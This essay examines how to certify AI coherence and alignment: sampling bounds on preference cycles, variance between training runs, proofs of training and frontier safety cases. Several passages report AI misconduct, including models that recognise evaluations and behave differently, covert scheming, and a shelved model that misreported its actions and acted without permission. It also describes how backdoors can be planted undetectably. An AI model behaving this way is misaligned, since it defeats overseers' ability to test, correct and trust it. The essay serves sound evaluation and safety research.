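That proof covers choices between lists of probabilities, not choices between events in the world. Suppose a dispatcher has one ambulance and two patients. Sending it to the first would raise that patient's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. A learned world model uses a transcript of the emergency call to estimate the benefit to the second patient. Its estimate is 40 points if the caller says "he can't breathe" but 60 if the caller says "he's struggling for air". The planner maximises expected survival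 given its estimates in both cases, yet the wording determines who gets the ambulance. To certify the whole system, a developer would have to prove that the world model treats equivalent descriptions alike, which is as hard as the original problem.

Planning ahead makes exact maximisation impractical. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans. A planner that examines only a sample of them may value the same option differently on different occasions, so its choices can form cycles. The proof would then have to bound the error in the planner's estimates.

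A person can write a utility function for 100 listed outcomes, but a general assistant would need utilities for outcomes nobody has thought of. A reward model could provide those utilities, but a powerful planner would tend to pick the outcomes that the reward model overrates.

The list of actions also has to come from somewhere. If a language model generates it from an open-ended request, the model can determine the result by leaving an action out. For example, if the list includes only two ambulances, a verified planner choosing from it will never send a helicopter.

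## What repeated tests can show about a model and about a procedure

A developer who can't prove that a model is coherent can still test it on a random sample of questions and calculate how many violations the sample could have missed. The same calculation works for a training procedure, but each complete training run counts as a single observation.

### Sampling in place of proof

Suppose a domain has 1,000 options and an evaluator draws 3,000 triples of options at random. The evaluator asks the model all three pairwise questions about each triple, with random sampling switched off so that each question has one answer, and finds no cycle. If a share $q$ of all triples were cyclic, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds

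$$1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0998\%.$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of triples are cyclic. In general, $n$ draws without a violation give an upper limit of roughly $3/n$. Finding a few cycles only raises the limit, to 0.16% after one cycle in 3,000 triples and 0.57% after ten.

A thousand options form 166,167,000 triples, so about 166,000 cycles could remain. Three million draws with no cycle found would reduce that to 166, and ruling out a single cycle by random sampling would take about 158 million draws. Asking about all 499,500 pairs would take fewer questions and show whether each triple is a cycle, but this works only for a fixed list of options.

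The remaining cycles may all involve one option. Suppose a purchasing agent ranks 999 options consistently, and a further option is a payment to an unknown account. The agent prefers the payment to its 53 favourite options but prefers each of the other 946 to the payment. Any favourite and any of the 946 then form a cycle with the payment, which makes 50,138 cycles. A test of 3,000 random triples has a 40% chance of missing them all. An evaluator who suspected the payment would have a 96% chance of finding a cycle by testing just 30 random triples that include it.

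Evaluators often don't know which faults to look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one response, in which auditor agents change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch what it does, and adapt their next attempt. This search can find rare faults that random questions would miss. But if it finds nothing, that does not set an upper limit on the rate of violations, because the agents did not draw their questions at random.

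### What the bound assumes

The limit of 0.1% holds only if the evaluator draws the triples independently. Suppose the evaluator saves effort by picking 30 options at random and testing 3,000 of the 4,060 triples among them. There is a 97% chance that the payment is not among the 30, and if it isn't, further testing on those options cannot reveal the problem.

The questions in use must also follow the same distribution as those in the test. If users meet cyclic triples 100 times as often as the test did, the limit rises from 0.1% to 10%. A trader looking for cycles may offer only such triples. Developers encounter such shifts in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures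 into new evaluations.

Finally, the model must behave the same way in the test as in actual use. This is the hardest assumption to check, because many models can distinguish tests from actual use.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, both picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more test-like 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%.

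Recognising a test can change what a model does. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might explain part of the improvement. The accompanying paper, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, supports that worry with causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they believe they are being tested.

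The problem has continued in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production. Such a test is therefore useful for comparing models, but the sampling bound requires the actual rate of violations, which can't be obtained from a test that distorts the rate in an unknown direction.

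Suppose a model recognises 90% of test questions and never produces a cycle on those. Only about 300 of the 3,000 triples then provide information about its behaviour in use, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test question, the tests set no limit.

Coherence tests may suffer less from this than honesty tests, since training rewards models for appearing honest far more than for appearing transitive. But a bare question such as "A or B?" looks like a survey, and a model might answer a survey differently from how it chooses when doing a task. OpenAI makes some of its tests more realistic by having models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. An evaluator could similarly test transitivity by placing the three choices in separate tasks taken from real work. For tasks that use tools, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses,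 and warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the test.

### Many questions, one training run

Even a test that meets all these assumptions gives only a product certificate. Asking the same model another million questions would tighten the upper limit on how often it violates coherence, but would not show how often its training procedure produces a bad model.

In a procedure certificate, each training run is one draw, so the formula for triples also applies to runs. If a share $f$ of runs produce a model that fails, $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-f)^n$.

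| Runs, all successful | Failure rates excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

One successful run is very weak evidence about a procedure. Even if nine runs in ten produced an incoherent model, a developer would have a 10% chance of getting a coherent one on the first run. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 runs if none fail, or 93 if one fails.

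The test used to judge each run can also be wrong. If all 59 models had a cycle rate just above 0.1%, about three would pass a test of 3,000 triples by luck. Using 7,000 triples per model cuts each model's chance of passing by luck to less than one in a thousand. The extra questions take little compute compared with the training.

The runs must repeat everything that the procedure leaves to chance. A developer might pretrain one model and fine-tune it 59 times, which takes much less compute than pretraining a new model each time. Those runs can certify the fine-tuning from that starting model, but not the whole procedure, because any fault from pretraining affects all 59. This matters especially for coherence, since ideal training with a KL penalty leaves the starting model's log-odds cycles intact.

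Developers train a frontier model once. If a full run costs $100 million, 59 runs would cost $5.9 billion, and 58 of the models would be used mainly as test data. A developer with one run could avoid this expense by showing that runs of its procedure hardly differ, since the first would then be a good guide to the rest. Studies of smaller models give mixed support for the idea that runs are this similar.

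### How much runs differ

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new last layer.

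On ordinary test sentences, every copy had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the subject and object changed places, as in judging whether "the nurse called the baker" implies that the baker called the nurse. A developer who had tested one copy would have known how well the other 99 did on ordinary sentences, but almost nothing about how they handled the swaps.

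Training did little to determine how the copies treated the swaps, so their behavior depended on small chance differences between runs. If the same is true of preferences, runs will differ most in situations unlike those in training, where a certificate for the procedure would be most useful.

Pretraining results also vary between runs. In 2021, Thibault Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds, and found that a measure of gender bias differed between them. The PolyPythias project (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs followed a similar course, but a few were outliers. A procedure that is stable on average can therefore still fail too often to be certified.

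There is less evidence on preferences. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found that cognitive biases varied little between seeds. Brown and Young trained each of their maze agents with only one seed. None of these studies measured how often a fixed procedure produces a language model with cyclic preferences. A direct experiment would be to train a small chat model from scratch 59 times and ask each resulting model about the same triples of options.

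### From small runs to a large one

Fifty-nine small-scale runs, each costing a hundredth as much as a full run, would together cost a little over half as much as one full run. They could certify the small-scale procedure, but applying the result to the large model requires a further assumption about how failure rates change with scale.

Mazeika and colleagues disagree with Ajayi and colleagues about whether coherence rises with scale, so evaluators can't safely assume that a larger model will be more coherent or less. Some failures may also appear only above a certain size. For example, a small model that can't recognise tests will behave as it ordinarily does during them, but a larger model trained by the same method may recognise them and behave differently.

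Small runs can still reveal problems before a larger run begins. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. This is a reasonable use of small runs because a failure is a warning, even if a success guarantees little. OpenAI cautions in *How we measure alignment* that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

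A developer could test the extrapolation by training many models at each of three sizes, using the failure rates at the two smaller sizes to predict the rate at the largest, and comparing the prediction with the result. A close match would make a prediction for full-size models more credible, though the developer's full-size model would still be a single draw from the training procedure.

### Proofs of training

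Cryptographic proofs of training can link a finished model to a certified procedure. They let an outsider check, without seeing the data or the weights, that a stated procedure run on stated data produced a particular set of weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the data, the program and the starting weights. Changing any of these later would produce a mismatch. Each training step takes a batch of data and calculates new weights from the old ones. For each step, the developer generates a proof that the calculation was correct and that the previous proof was valid, so one short proof at the end covers the whole run.

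Generating such proofs takes a lot of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested a system on an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on 16 images at a time. Proving one step took 15 minutes, so proving a short run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days at that rate. The final proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took 130 milliseconds however many steps it covered. In 2023, Haochen Sun and colleagues had reported a much faster system, zkDL, that could prove one step for a network of about the same size in under a second. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and process far more data at each step, so these results are far from covering a frontier training run.

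A less computationally demanding method is to save the weights at regular intervals and let an inspector rerun parts of the training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called proof of learning, in 2021. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the developer departed from the stated procedure in 100 of them. An inspector who reruns 300 random segments has about a 95% chance of catching this, but only a 3% chance if the developer departed from the procedure in just one segment. The inspector must also allow for small numerical differences between computers, which leaves some room for cheating.

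Either method has to cover the source of randomness. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for one simple type of model, someone can follow the training algorithm on the given data and still plant a hidden trigger by tampering only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the trigger, even with full access to the finished model. A developer could also try 20 seeds and prove only the run it liked best. Drawing the seed from a public source after the developer has committed to the data and program would address both problems, if the developer also had to report every run it started.

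### What developers now offer

Frontier developers have begun to write safety cases, which are broader and less exact than either kind of certificate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Other industries with dangerous technology have long relied on safety cases.

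OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

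Most of OpenAI's recommendations concern the training procedure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists reviews of training data, penalties for models that exploit their test environments, stronger isolation, and an alert system that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would help investigators after an incident but would not prove how the weights were produced. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each senior manager who reviews a safety case should be able to veto the run. Other recommendations concern the model, such as tracking whether it recognises tests and blocking progress above a set threshold.

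These measures could make bad outcomes less likely, but none gives a failure rate for the procedure or tests an axiom. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a claim about coherence would need separate evidence about the starting model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the list a good one to aspire to but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

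On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was better at sustaining effort on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

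The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which makes a pass more informative than if every model passed. But the finding concerns only one model, and a single failure rules out only failure rates below 5%. A single success would rule out only failure rates above 95%. OpenAI can't pool this result with the better one for GPT-6 Astra unless the same procedure produced both models.

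OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to thezvi. This is sensible, but repeated attempts increase the chance that a faulty model will pass the tests. Suppose every attempt produces a faulty model, and the tests pass a faulty model 5% of the time. After 14 attempts, there is a 51% chance that at least one will have passed. Anyone judging a model that passed would therefore need to know how many earlier versions had failed.

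By November 2026, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring safety reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. A secure sandbox can limit the harm from a model with incoherent preferences, so this kind of assurance doesn't require a certificate of coherence.

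OpenAI also agreed that month to let four outside organisations assess parts of its work. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion (covert action against the developers' intentions). The table compares these claims with OpenAI's other assurances.

| Assurance | About the procedure | About the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Managers review each run, and serious alerts can stop it | Developers measure alignment and test recognition |
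| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | This model fell short on honesty and staying within its task |
| Claims that Apollo will assess | Training did not reward subversion | Strong tests don't elicit subversion, it has not occurred in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it |

Apollo's claim about training comes closest to being about a procedure, but it concerns what the training rewarded, not how often such training produces a subversive model. A model can also acquire a disposition that training never specifically rewarded, as the maze agents did.

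METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It will be able to sample versions of the model saved at different points in training. Comparing them could show when a problem appeared, but since they all come from one run, they can't show how often other runs would have the same problem.
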